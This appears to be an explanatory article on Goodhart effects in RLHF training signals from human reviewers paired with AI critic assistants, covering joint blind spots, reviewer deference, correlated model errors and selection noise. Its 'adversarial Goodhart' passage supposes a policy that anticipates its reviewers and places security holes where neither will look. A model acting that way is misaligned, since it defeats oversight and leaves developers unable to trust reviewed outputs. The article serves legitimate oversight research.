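# Goodhart effects in training signals from human-AI review teams

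## How reviewers and AI assistants produce a training signal, and how optimizing it goes wrong

A Goodhart effect is a failure that comes from optimizing a measure in place of the thing it stands for. The idea, which began in economics, matters in artificial intelligence because developers can seldom measure what they want from a model, such as whether an essay is honest or a program is secure. Developers therefore pay people to judge the model's outputs, and they train the model to earn good judgments. Where outputs are hard to check, some developers also give the reviewer an AI assistant that comments on each output. The reviewer and the assistant make up a review team, and the team's verdicts are an oversight signal when a developer uses them to train a model.

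### Training a model on verdicts

The standard way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) still treats it as the canonical recipe. The recipe starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible output. Researchers call a rule that does this a policy, and the model before training on verdicts is the initial policy.

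The developer samples several outputs for one prompt, and a reviewer ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine outputs at a time, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

Training needs many more verdicts than people can supply, and a single human comparison costs a dollar or more in 2026, according to Lambert. So the developer trains a separate model, called a reward model, to predict the reviewers' verdicts. It gives each output a score, and the first output's score minus the second's is the predicted log odds that a reviewer would prefer the first. A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% predicted chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead to 88%.

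In an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 70% of the time. Both figures are close to the 73% rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

In the last step the policy produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Pushed too hard, this step can end in repeated phrases or nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, which grows as the policy moves away from the initial policy. The usual yardstick for that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

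$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $\pi$ the trained one, and $y$ runs over the possible outputs. The divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. It is zero if the two policies are the same. A simple case is best-of-n sampling, in which the developer leaves the model unchanged, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for the best of four outputs and 5.9 for the best of a thousand.

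KL divergence measures how much a policy's output probabilities have changed, so a KL penalty limits harmful and useful changes alike. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behavior a great deal while increasing KL divergence only slightly.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. When a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics problems, developers train on the result of that check. Review verdicts still matter for problems that no automatic check covers, such as a security hole in code that passes all its tests.

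### Where the assistant enters

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a user asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path only if the file is inside the directory "/safedir". The model's answer checks whether the absolute path starts with "/safedir". This looks right, and a hurried reviewer might well accept it. But a path into a directory called "/safedir_old" also passes this check, and so does a symbolic link inside "/safedir", which is a file that points to another file, in this case one outside the directory.

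The reviewer sees the answer alongside a critique by CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find faults in other models' outputs. The critique identifies both flaws and recommends using a different Python function, commonpath, or a more robust method. After reading it, the reviewer checks the program again and gives it a lower mark. The assistant comes in after the outputs are sampled and before the reviewer gives a verdict. The reward model then learns from the assisted verdicts just as it would from unassisted ones.

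A false approval is a wrong output that the reviewer or the team accepts as right. To look for false approvals, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the extra search step that makes its critiques more thorough, on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second reviewer checked "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. Part of the gap reflects selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Even so, the original reviewers had evidently missed many errors that a person could recognize with the help of a critique.

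Assistance can also make the combined verdict more accurate than that of people or AI alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual reviewers were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. The researchers then used the AI's verdict wherever it was confident and sent the other 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. That raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the people search results and quotations the AI had gathered raised it to 91.3%.

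The kind of help mattered, because reviewers who also saw the AI's own label and its confidence tended to follow the label when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, warns of an extreme case in which a reviewer who is given the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. The reviewer's judgment would then add nothing, and the team would make the same errors as the assistant.

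An AI assistant changes the kind of errors reviewers make as well as the number. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human verdicts are noisy but have little bias, while AI verdicts have little noise and more bias. Noise largely averages out over thousands of comparisons, but a reward model will learn an error that recurs in the same kind of case as if it were a preference. McAleese and colleagues warn that the AI critics in their own method may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. They did not test this by training a code-writing model on assisted verdicts, because the comparison would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

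The path-checking program shows how that assumption could fail. In a hypothetical continuation of their example, training on assisted verdicts teaches the policy to use commonpath, as the critique recommended. The new program blocks the path into "/safedir_old", but it still lets the symbolic link through unless it first works out where the link leads, because commonpath only compares the text of two paths. If the critic has no comment on the new program and the reviewer takes that as a good sign, the team approves it even though it still has one of the two original holes.

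### Goal and proxy

In this example, the developer's goal is a function that never opens a file outside the permitted directory. The proxy, which is measured in place of the goal, is the team's verdict. A proxy can be inexact without doing harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a proxy reward as misspecified when its ranking of outputs differs from the goal's, so that some worse program ranks above a better one.

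In RLHF, the reward model is a proxy for the reviewers' verdicts, which are themselves a proxy for the goal. Gao and colleagues studied the gap between the reward model and the verdicts by replacing the human reviewers with a large reward model and training smaller ones on its labels. They note that their setup leaves out the gap between the verdicts and the goal, which arises when reviewers choose outputs that only appear to be what they want. Collecting more verdicts narrows the first gap but not the second if the new verdicts contain the same mistakes.

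A small numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how optimization can turn a useful proxy into a harmful one. A model has three possible outputs, with initial probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score unrelated to quality, and the rare third output has the highest reward. Training under a KL penalty multiplies each output's initial probability by exp(reward/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. The table uses spurious scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, added here for illustration, which give rewards of 0.58, 0.40 and 0.64.

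| Penalty weight λ | Share of third output | Average reward (proxy) | Average acceptability (goal) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 2% | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 | 3.5 |

With moderate optimization, reward and acceptability both improve, because training mostly shifts probability from the second output to the first. With strong optimization, reward keeps rising while acceptability falls well below its initial level. A developer who tracked only the reward would see steady progress. Checking the initial policy's outputs would not have revealed the problem either, because reward and acceptability correlate positively there and the third output is very rare.

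### Four ways the link can break

The name goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes." The better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. Neither explains why the collapse happens. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed four different mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, then formalized. They acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. Applied to the review of the path-checking program, the four are:

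- Regressional Goodhart: the program with the highest score out of many is probably a good one, but it probably also had a lenient reviewer or a critic that happened to miss something, so selecting for high scores also selects for that luck.
- Extremal Goodhart: the developer tested the team on short, ordinary functions, and training pushes the policy toward long or strange programs for which a clean critique no longer indicates that the code is secure.
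- Causal Goodhart: secure programs used to come with thorough comments because careful programmers wrote both, and a policy that adds comments raises its score without closing any hole.
- Adversarial Goodhart: a policy with an aim of its own anticipates what the critic and the reviewer will check, and places the hole where neither will look.

The categories often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant say, and an adversary can exploit any of the other three. They can also be hard to tell apart. Gao and colleagues use the same symptom, answers that grow longer without getting better, to illustrate both the extremal and the causal kind. In the extremal case, length indicated quality up to a point that training has passed. In the causal case, length and quality had a common cause, and length alone never improved the answers.

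OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) raises the worry that models trained on human evaluations may learn to produce outputs that look good but contain errors people systematically fail to notice. It proposes AI-written critiques as a remedy. On summaries with a planted flaw, critiques raised the share of cases in which reviewers spotted the flaw from 27% to 45%, which means reviewers with critiques still missed it in 55% of cases.

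Suppose an initial policy writes 100 programs, 20 of them flawed. The team catches 15 of the flawed programs and approves the other five. If training only removed what the team rejects, 85 programs would remain, and the error rate would drop from 20% to about 6%. Every remaining error would lie in the joint blind spot, the class of errors that neither the person nor the assistant detects.

That is only the simplest possibility. Hidden errors might become rarer if what the policy learns from the visible ones carries over to them. They might also become more common, like the third output in the table, if a program with a hidden flaw scores better than a sound one. What happens to the errors a team cannot see if training removes the ones it can, and which of the four categories would have let us predict it?

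## Which errors a person and an AI assistant both miss

Even before anyone trains a model on its verdicts, a review team has a joint blind spot, which is the set of errors that both the person and the assistant miss. Suppose a person working alone misses 40% of the errors in a model's outputs and the assistant misses 30%. The joint blind spot could then be anywhere from 0% to 30% of the errors, depending on how much their misses overlap. It is 0% if the person catches everything the assistant misses, and 30% if the person catches none of it, in which case the person's check adds nothing.

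### The joint miss rate

What decides between these cases is the correlation between the two sets of misses. Let *a* be the person's miss rate, *b* the assistant's, and ρ the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each error: whether the person misses it and whether the assistant does. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

Suppose a person misses a fraction *a* of errors and an AI assistant misses a fraction *b*. If the misses are independent, meaning that the assistant missing an error doesn't change the chance that the person misses it, both miss a fraction *ab*. If the misses have correlation *ρ*, the joint miss rate is *ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)). With miss rates of 0.4 and 0.3, the square root is about 0.22, so every 0.1 of correlation adds about 2.2 percentage points to the joint miss rate.

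| Relation between the misses | Errors both miss | Share of the assistant's misses that the person catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 60% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 23% | 23% |
| Person always defers to the assistant | 30% | 0% |

The last row describes a person who approves whatever the assistant doesn't criticize. Their miss rate falls from 40% to the assistant's 30%, so a developer who compares assisted with unassisted reviewers will see an improvement. The comparison doesn't show that two independent checks would have missed only 12% of errors.

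The formula describes a team that rejects an output whenever either member finds the error. Real teams can do worse, because a person may dismiss a correct criticism. Adding reviewers averages out random slips, but it doesn't help with an error that all of them miss.

Errors that a person and an AI assistant both miss are hard to measure, because someone has to know about them without relying on the team to find them. McAleese and colleagues used two sets of buggy code in their study of CriticGPT. One set contained bugs that a contractor had already caught in ChatGPT's answers, so it left out every bug that people overlook. For the other set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe, but the model had not made them itself. Neither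 set therefore measures how many of a model's natural errors a team would miss.

A person and an AI assistant can both miss an error because it is hard for anyone to find, because the person defers to the assistant, or because the assistant shares the faults of the model it is checking. These causes call for different remedies.

### Errors that are hard for everyone

Two reviewers who never communicate can miss the same errors because some errors are harder than others. In an invented example, half the errors are easy and half are hard. The person misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and the assistant misses 5% and 55%. Overall, the person misses 40% of errors and the assistant misses 30%. If their misses were independent across all errors, 12% would get past both reviewers. If their misses are independent only within each half, 19.5% get past both, and almost all of those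 are hard.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides real data for this calculation. Lay people recruited online answered questions without help, and GPT-5-mini answered the same questions. These came from eight test sets covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and detecting deceptive behavior. On the 952 questions held back for testing, the AI was wrong 31.1% of the time and the people's majority answer was wrong 50.1% of the time. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

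If that last figure refers to the same questions and majority answers, the people and the AI were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, which means the people missed 71% of those the AI got wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 16%, so the correlation was roughly 0.3.

Much of this overlap came from differences in difficulty between the test sets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the AI was right 19% of the time and the people 12.5%. On FACTS Search, a fact-finding test, the figures were 87% and 69%. If errors had been independent within each test set, both would have been wrong on about 19% of questions, which accounts for roughly half of the excess over the rate expected if errors were independent across all questions. The other half must come from questions within a set that were hard for both, or from something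 else the people and the AI had in common.

The correlation between human and AI errors therefore depends partly on the test, and it can be lower when the tasks are more uniform. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, unassisted raters judged sentences on which the AI had low confidence. They were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong, which works out to a correlation of only about 0.1.

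The person and the AI may also give different wrong answers to the same question, and a developer could then tell from their disagreement that something is wrong. The 22% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often the two would have agreed on a mistake.

Some of the differences between people and AI in Xu and colleagues' data are encouraging. In one deception-detection test, people noticed social manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats. In another, people spotted warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI found sabotage hidden in routine operations. A team that combined these strengths would miss few such cases, but it would need to know when to trust which member. On the deception tests, the AI's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so sending a person only the cases the AI was unsure about would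 not pick out the ones it gets wrong.

A person and an AI assistant can both miss bugs in difficult programs. McAleese and colleagues took hard competition problems and sampled many ChatGPT solutions until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code, and they succeeded less often on harder problems. Showing them critiques from an early critic model did not help significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to find each pair but only one critique of each solution. A critic given more computing power might have done better, as might a person who could run the program.

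Missing information causes a person and an AI assistant to miss the same errors, even when neither finds the task intellectually hard. If neither can see a file that a program depends on, neither will notice that the program misreads it. They need access to the file, because reading the program more carefully will not reveal the error.

Human and AI reviewers of scientific papers don't always check the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI systems: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Of the AI criticisms, 26% made points that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. For example, the AI systems often read the submitted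 source code, which one of the scientists admitted to not doing regularly because it takes so long.

Even combined, the three AI systems missed about 41% of the human criticisms that the scientists rated correct, significant and well supported. Their most common weakness was limited knowledge of what is normal in a particular field. They also reported information as missing when it was in the paper, because they failed to keep track of it across long documents.

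These figures cover only flaws that at least one reviewer raised, so they exclude flaws that both the person and the AI missed. The method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping gives an indirect estimate of how many were missed. If two reviewers search independently, the share of one reviewer's points that the other repeats estimates the share of findable flaws that the other catches. A second human reviewer repeated about 26% of a first one's criticisms, and a single AI system repeated 27%. Taken at face value, these rates imply that a person and an AI system would together miss a little over half of the findable flaws (0.74 × 0.73). If conspicuous flaws attract everyone, as seems likely, both catch rates are overestimates and the true figure is higher. The calculation is only a rough extension of the published results, partly because the AI systems could list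 no more than five points per paper.

### When the person follows the assistant

Two well-known biases can lead a person to miss the same errors as the assistant. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias can make a person check too little. Confirmation bias is harder to correct because it distorts the checking itself, so a person who spends longer on an answer may only become more sure of it.

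Recchia and colleagues tested people on questions that few could answer unaided. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They guessed first, then questioned an AI model that they knew was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

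People alone were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model they were right 71% of the time, still significantly below the model's own 75%. The conversation moved them toward the model's original answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Their opinion moved by 1.51 on a log-odds scale toward right answers, enough to take someone from 50% to 82% confidence, and by 0.80 toward wrong ones, enough to take the same person from 50% to 69%.

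Each participant faced one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got it right. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by asking in several ways. Such questioning works only when the model's mistakes are inconsistent. If the model gives the same wrong answer however the question is phrased, people have no contradiction to notice and may take the consistency as a sign of reliability.

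The second study gave people much more opportunity to check. A group of 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, again 75% correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without. People were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer in the second wave of the study did not remove this effect.

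Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since a reader who verifies one correct detail in the AI's explanation may take it as support for the conclusion. Part of the rise could instead come from misleading online material about the questions that misled GPT-4. The quality of the help also matters, and experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

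Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they were also right 73% of the time. Equally accurate verdicts can still differ in how useful they are for training. Averaging more verdicts helps when people work alone, because they tend to make different errors, but it can't remove the AI's errors when people defer to it and repeat them.

Earlier results were more encouraging. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed that data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6). A replication showed a wider gap (3.6 against 5.8). Recchia and colleagues suggest that people succeeded by answering when they already knew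 the answer and deferring to the model when they did not, and that cross-examining the model helped little.

Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove that interrogation failed. The pattern did not appear on a reading test. If the explanation is right, the advantage came from facts that people knew and the model did not, so it will shrink as models learn more.

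In code review, a person can defer to an AI assistant by adding little to its critique, which is subtler than accepting a wrong verdict. The contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer, yet they caught far fewer inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. When they started from a critique written by CriticGPT, they often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added new ones.

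The results fit this division of labor. On bugs that people had caught earlier, teams wrote more complete critiques than people alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. The person improved accuracy, as teams reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did. A person who filters the assistant's comments protects the developer against false alarms but does little about the errors the assistant doesn't mention. In the formula, the team's miss rate therefore stays close to the assistant's, even if the person judges every comment well.

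*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a similar effect on attention. It reports a feasibility study suggesting that a detailed AI critique covers a lot of evidence but also influences which issues human supervisors attend to. Xu and colleagues found an extreme case when they had GPT-5-mini split each task into smaller questions and pass the uncertain ones to people. This improved results on several kinds of task, but not on any of the deception tests. For a conversation about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced questions about gardening advice, and nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

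How much people over-rely on an assistant depends heavily on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, using a separate group of raters for each. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgments together were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI judged correctly, against 71.3% for raters without help. On the sentences the AI judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Raters who saw only search results and selected quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI judged correctly. On those it judged wrongly, they were right on 64.0%, against 61.5% for raters without help, a difference that could be chance.

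Quotations may have been harmless because an AI can collect sound evidence and then draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a reader who sees only the evidence is not misled by that conclusion. Hiding the conclusion will not help if the evidence leaves out the decisive fact.

These benefits did not last. By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them, and a display that included the AI's judgments and confidence now lowered their overall accuracy on the difficult sentences. A developer who tests a display once, on new reviewers, may misjudge the effect it will have a few months later.

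The most favorable findings come from law. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers used an AI assistant to check legal requirements. They followed some of its incorrect recommendations but caught most of its mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its errors hurt them. Teams generally did better than either the people or the assistant alone.

These studies disagree partly because they define over-reliance differently. Jain and colleagues, like the legal study, define it as people making mistakes they would have avoided without help. Xu and colleagues use the term more loosely. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's own answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. This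 is not over-reliance by the stricter definition, because the help did not make people worse on the questions the AI got wrong.

The rest probably comes from the tasks. Recchia and colleagues' participants were barely above chance on their own and knew that the AI was usually right, so it made sense for them to defer. The raters in the Google DeepMind study worked on sentences where they were more accurate than the AI, and they could compare a sentence with a quotation. Legal requirements may also be easier to check one at a time than a whole answer about surgery or Lojban grammar. If so, people defer most on the tasks where they are least able to check the AI's answer, which are also the tasks where a developer most wants a second opinion.

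Showing people arguments for both sides has had mixed results. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, it left overall accuracy about the same but made people more accurate when the model was wrong. In the Google DeepMind study, a similar display neither helped nor harmed the raters, who may have ignored it.

### When the assistant resembles the model under review

An assistant's miss rate depends on whose errors it is checking. If it comes from the same model family as the policy, it may accept a false claim for the same reason that the policy produced it. In the example, suppose the assistant misses 30% of errors in general but 50% of the policy's. Even if the person and the assistant miss errors independently, the share that both miss rises from 12% to 20%. A person who always defers to the assistant misses 50%, more than the 40% they would miss alone.

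Measuring such similarity takes some care, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Let $c_{\text{exp}}$ be the share of cases in which two independent reviewers would be both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ the share observed. A standard measure called error consistency is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

*k* is zero if the person and the assistant succeed or fail together as often as chance predicts, and one if they always do. For the pair in the table, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. With a correlation of 0.5, they agree 76% of the time, which gives a *k* of about 0.49.

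Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model gives each option. They then had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to difficult questions without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

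More accurate models tend to resemble the judges more, so some of this preference could be deserved. But the relation between similarity and preference remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They point out that this does not establish that similarity causes the preference. Establishing that would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

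Using a different company's model as the assistant reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the second (13% expected by chance). Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models agreed on their errors even across companies.

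Those chance figures hold only if every wrong option is equally tempting. Test writers often include one that looks especially plausible, which would attract people as well as models that have nothing else in common. Some of the agreement therefore again comes from shared difficulty, and switching to an assistant from another company would not remove it.

An AI judge in this study marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. As a result, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it gave no credit for correct answers to questions it got wrong. An assistant used in training could therefore approve mistakes it shares with the policy and object to some of the policy's better answers.

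Goel and colleagues also found this link with accuracy in 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers built them, and harder questions explained little of the trend. If this trend continues, developers will depend more on AI assistants to find errors that people no longer can, while the assistants become more likely to share those errors.

The newer AI systems in the peer-review study also made overlapping criticisms, although they came from three different companies. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared single criticisms from two AI systems, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, versus about 3% for two human reviewers. Review length explains some of the gap, because AI reviews had about four points each and human ones about nine, and a pair drawn from two short lists is more likely to match. That could account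 for a factor of two, but the actual difference was at least sixfold. Adding a second and third AI assistant to a team will therefore usually reduce the share of errors it misses by less than the assistants' separate miss rates suggest.

An assistant can be useful even when it shares an origin with the model it reviews. CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT whose code it reviewed started from the same partly trained model, and CriticGPT still found many errors in ChatGPT's answers. Further training can also lead related models to miss different errors. McAleese and colleagues trained another set of models only to classify code as sound or tampered with. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

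Training can also create new gaps in what a critic catches. Without its extra search step, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs it trained on. So the errors an assistant misses depend on its training examples as well as its model family, and a developer has to measure its miss rate on a particular policy by testing it on errors that policy actually makes.

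## Regressional Goodhart: selecting for noise in the team's verdicts

Some of a review team's mistakes would not recur if the team reviewed the same output again. A tired reviewer skims a program they would have read closely in the morning, or a critic fails to mention a bug that it points out on most other attempts. Suppose for now that all the team's errors are of this kind. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring outputs will still keep some overrated ones, because an overly favorable verdict raises a score just as real quality does.

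### How much of a high score is luck

Manheim and Garrabrant model regressional Goodhart with a single equation, in which the proxy *M* is the goal *G* plus random noise ξ:

$$M = G + \xi$$

For a review team, *M* is the score and *G* is the output's true quality. Suppose that quality and noise both follow normal distributions, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$, and that the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with quality. The best prediction of quality from the score is then a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is $\sigma_G^2$, because the noise is unrelated to quality, and the variance of the score is $\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2$. With average quality μ, this gives

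$$E[G \mid M = m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}\,(m - \mu)$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. If quality and noise vary equally, it is one half. An output that scores 2 points above average then has an expected quality 1 point above average, and noise accounts for the other point. Gao and colleagues give the same formula for reward models and show that it holds approximately for other noise distributions if the noise stays within narrow bounds.

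Stronger selection increases both the loss from noise and the expected quality of the chosen output. If quality and noise both have a variance of 1, the best-scoring of four outputs scores 1.46 above average and has an expected quality of 0.73. The best-scoring of a thousand scores 4.58 and has an expected quality of 2.29, compared with about 3.24 if the verdicts were perfect. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can never make quality fall as the score rises. They did see quality fall, so their experiments must have involved a different kind of noise or another Goodhart effect.

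### Adding reviewers

An obvious remedy is to average several verdicts on each output. Let the noise in each verdict have variance *s*², and let *r* be the correlation between the noise in any two verdicts. The variance of the total noise in *n* verdicts is the sum of *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1 - r}{n}\right)$$

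The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but *rs*² remains however many reviewers the developer adds. With five reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, the noise variance is 0.6*s*², and adding more reviewers can never bring it below 0.5*s*². With five independent reviewers, it would be 0.2*s*².

The table shows the expected quality of an output whose average score is 2 points above the mean, assuming the noise in a single verdict has the same variance as quality.

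| Number of reviewers | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 1.31 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.33 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of reviewers is worth only two independent ones. AI judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models was worth 2.18 independent votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates 3.51 for a bank of ten.

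The noise that reviewers share is sometimes a chance error rather than a permanent blind spot. If five people read the same critique, and the critic happened to leave out a bug that it usually catches, all five may miss the bug. Giving each person a separately generated critique would make their errors largely independent. If the critic leaves out the bug every time, new critiques won't help, and if the people also miss it, the bug belongs to the joint blind spot. A developer can tell these cases apart by running the critic on the same output several times.

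### When extreme errors are common

Normally distributed noise very rarely produces extreme errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) keep the equation *M* = *G* + ξ but vary the distribution of the noise, and examine the outputs with the highest scores. They call the Goodhart effect weak if further optimization doesn't advance the goal, and strong if it harms the goal.

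When noise and quality are both normally distributed, stricter selection keeps raising the average quality of the top outputs, while the correlation between their scores and their quality falls toward zero extremely slowly.

If the noise is exponential and quality lies between 0 and 1, the average quality of the outputs that pass levels off as the passing score rises. When an exponential variable exceeds a threshold, the expected excess is the same whatever the threshold. Once the passing score is above 1, the highest possible quality, raising it further selects only for more noise, and the mix of good and bad outputs that pass stays the same. If the noise averages 0.1, expected quality stops rising at about 0.9.

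With power-law noise, which produces extreme values much more often than Gaussian noise, average quality rises at first as selection gets stricter, then falls back to what it would be without selection. A poor output needs more luck than a good one to reach a high passing score. Under a power law, the outputs that needed more luck also tend to exceed that score by more, so the highest scores go disproportionately to poor outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such noise is that a developer should keep at least the top 49% of outputs if scores have a correlation of 0.9 with quality, and at least the top 14% if the correlation is 0.99.

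These results assume that the error has nothing to do with quality, which is doubtful for a review team. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If quality has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, then for normal variables expected quality rises with a high passing score at the rate

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

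When *c* = 0, this equals the fraction in the earlier formula. If quality varies more than the error, average quality rises without limit for any covariance, even though the correlation among top outputs fades. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart.

A negative covariance means that reviewers tend to overrate poor outputs and underrate good ones. This usually raises expected quality at a given high score, because scores vary less and fewer outputs reach that score. But it lowers the average quality of the outputs a developer keeps if they always keep a fixed top-scoring share. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the top 1% by score average 2.18 above the mean in quality if the covariance is zero, but 1.97 if it is −0.3.

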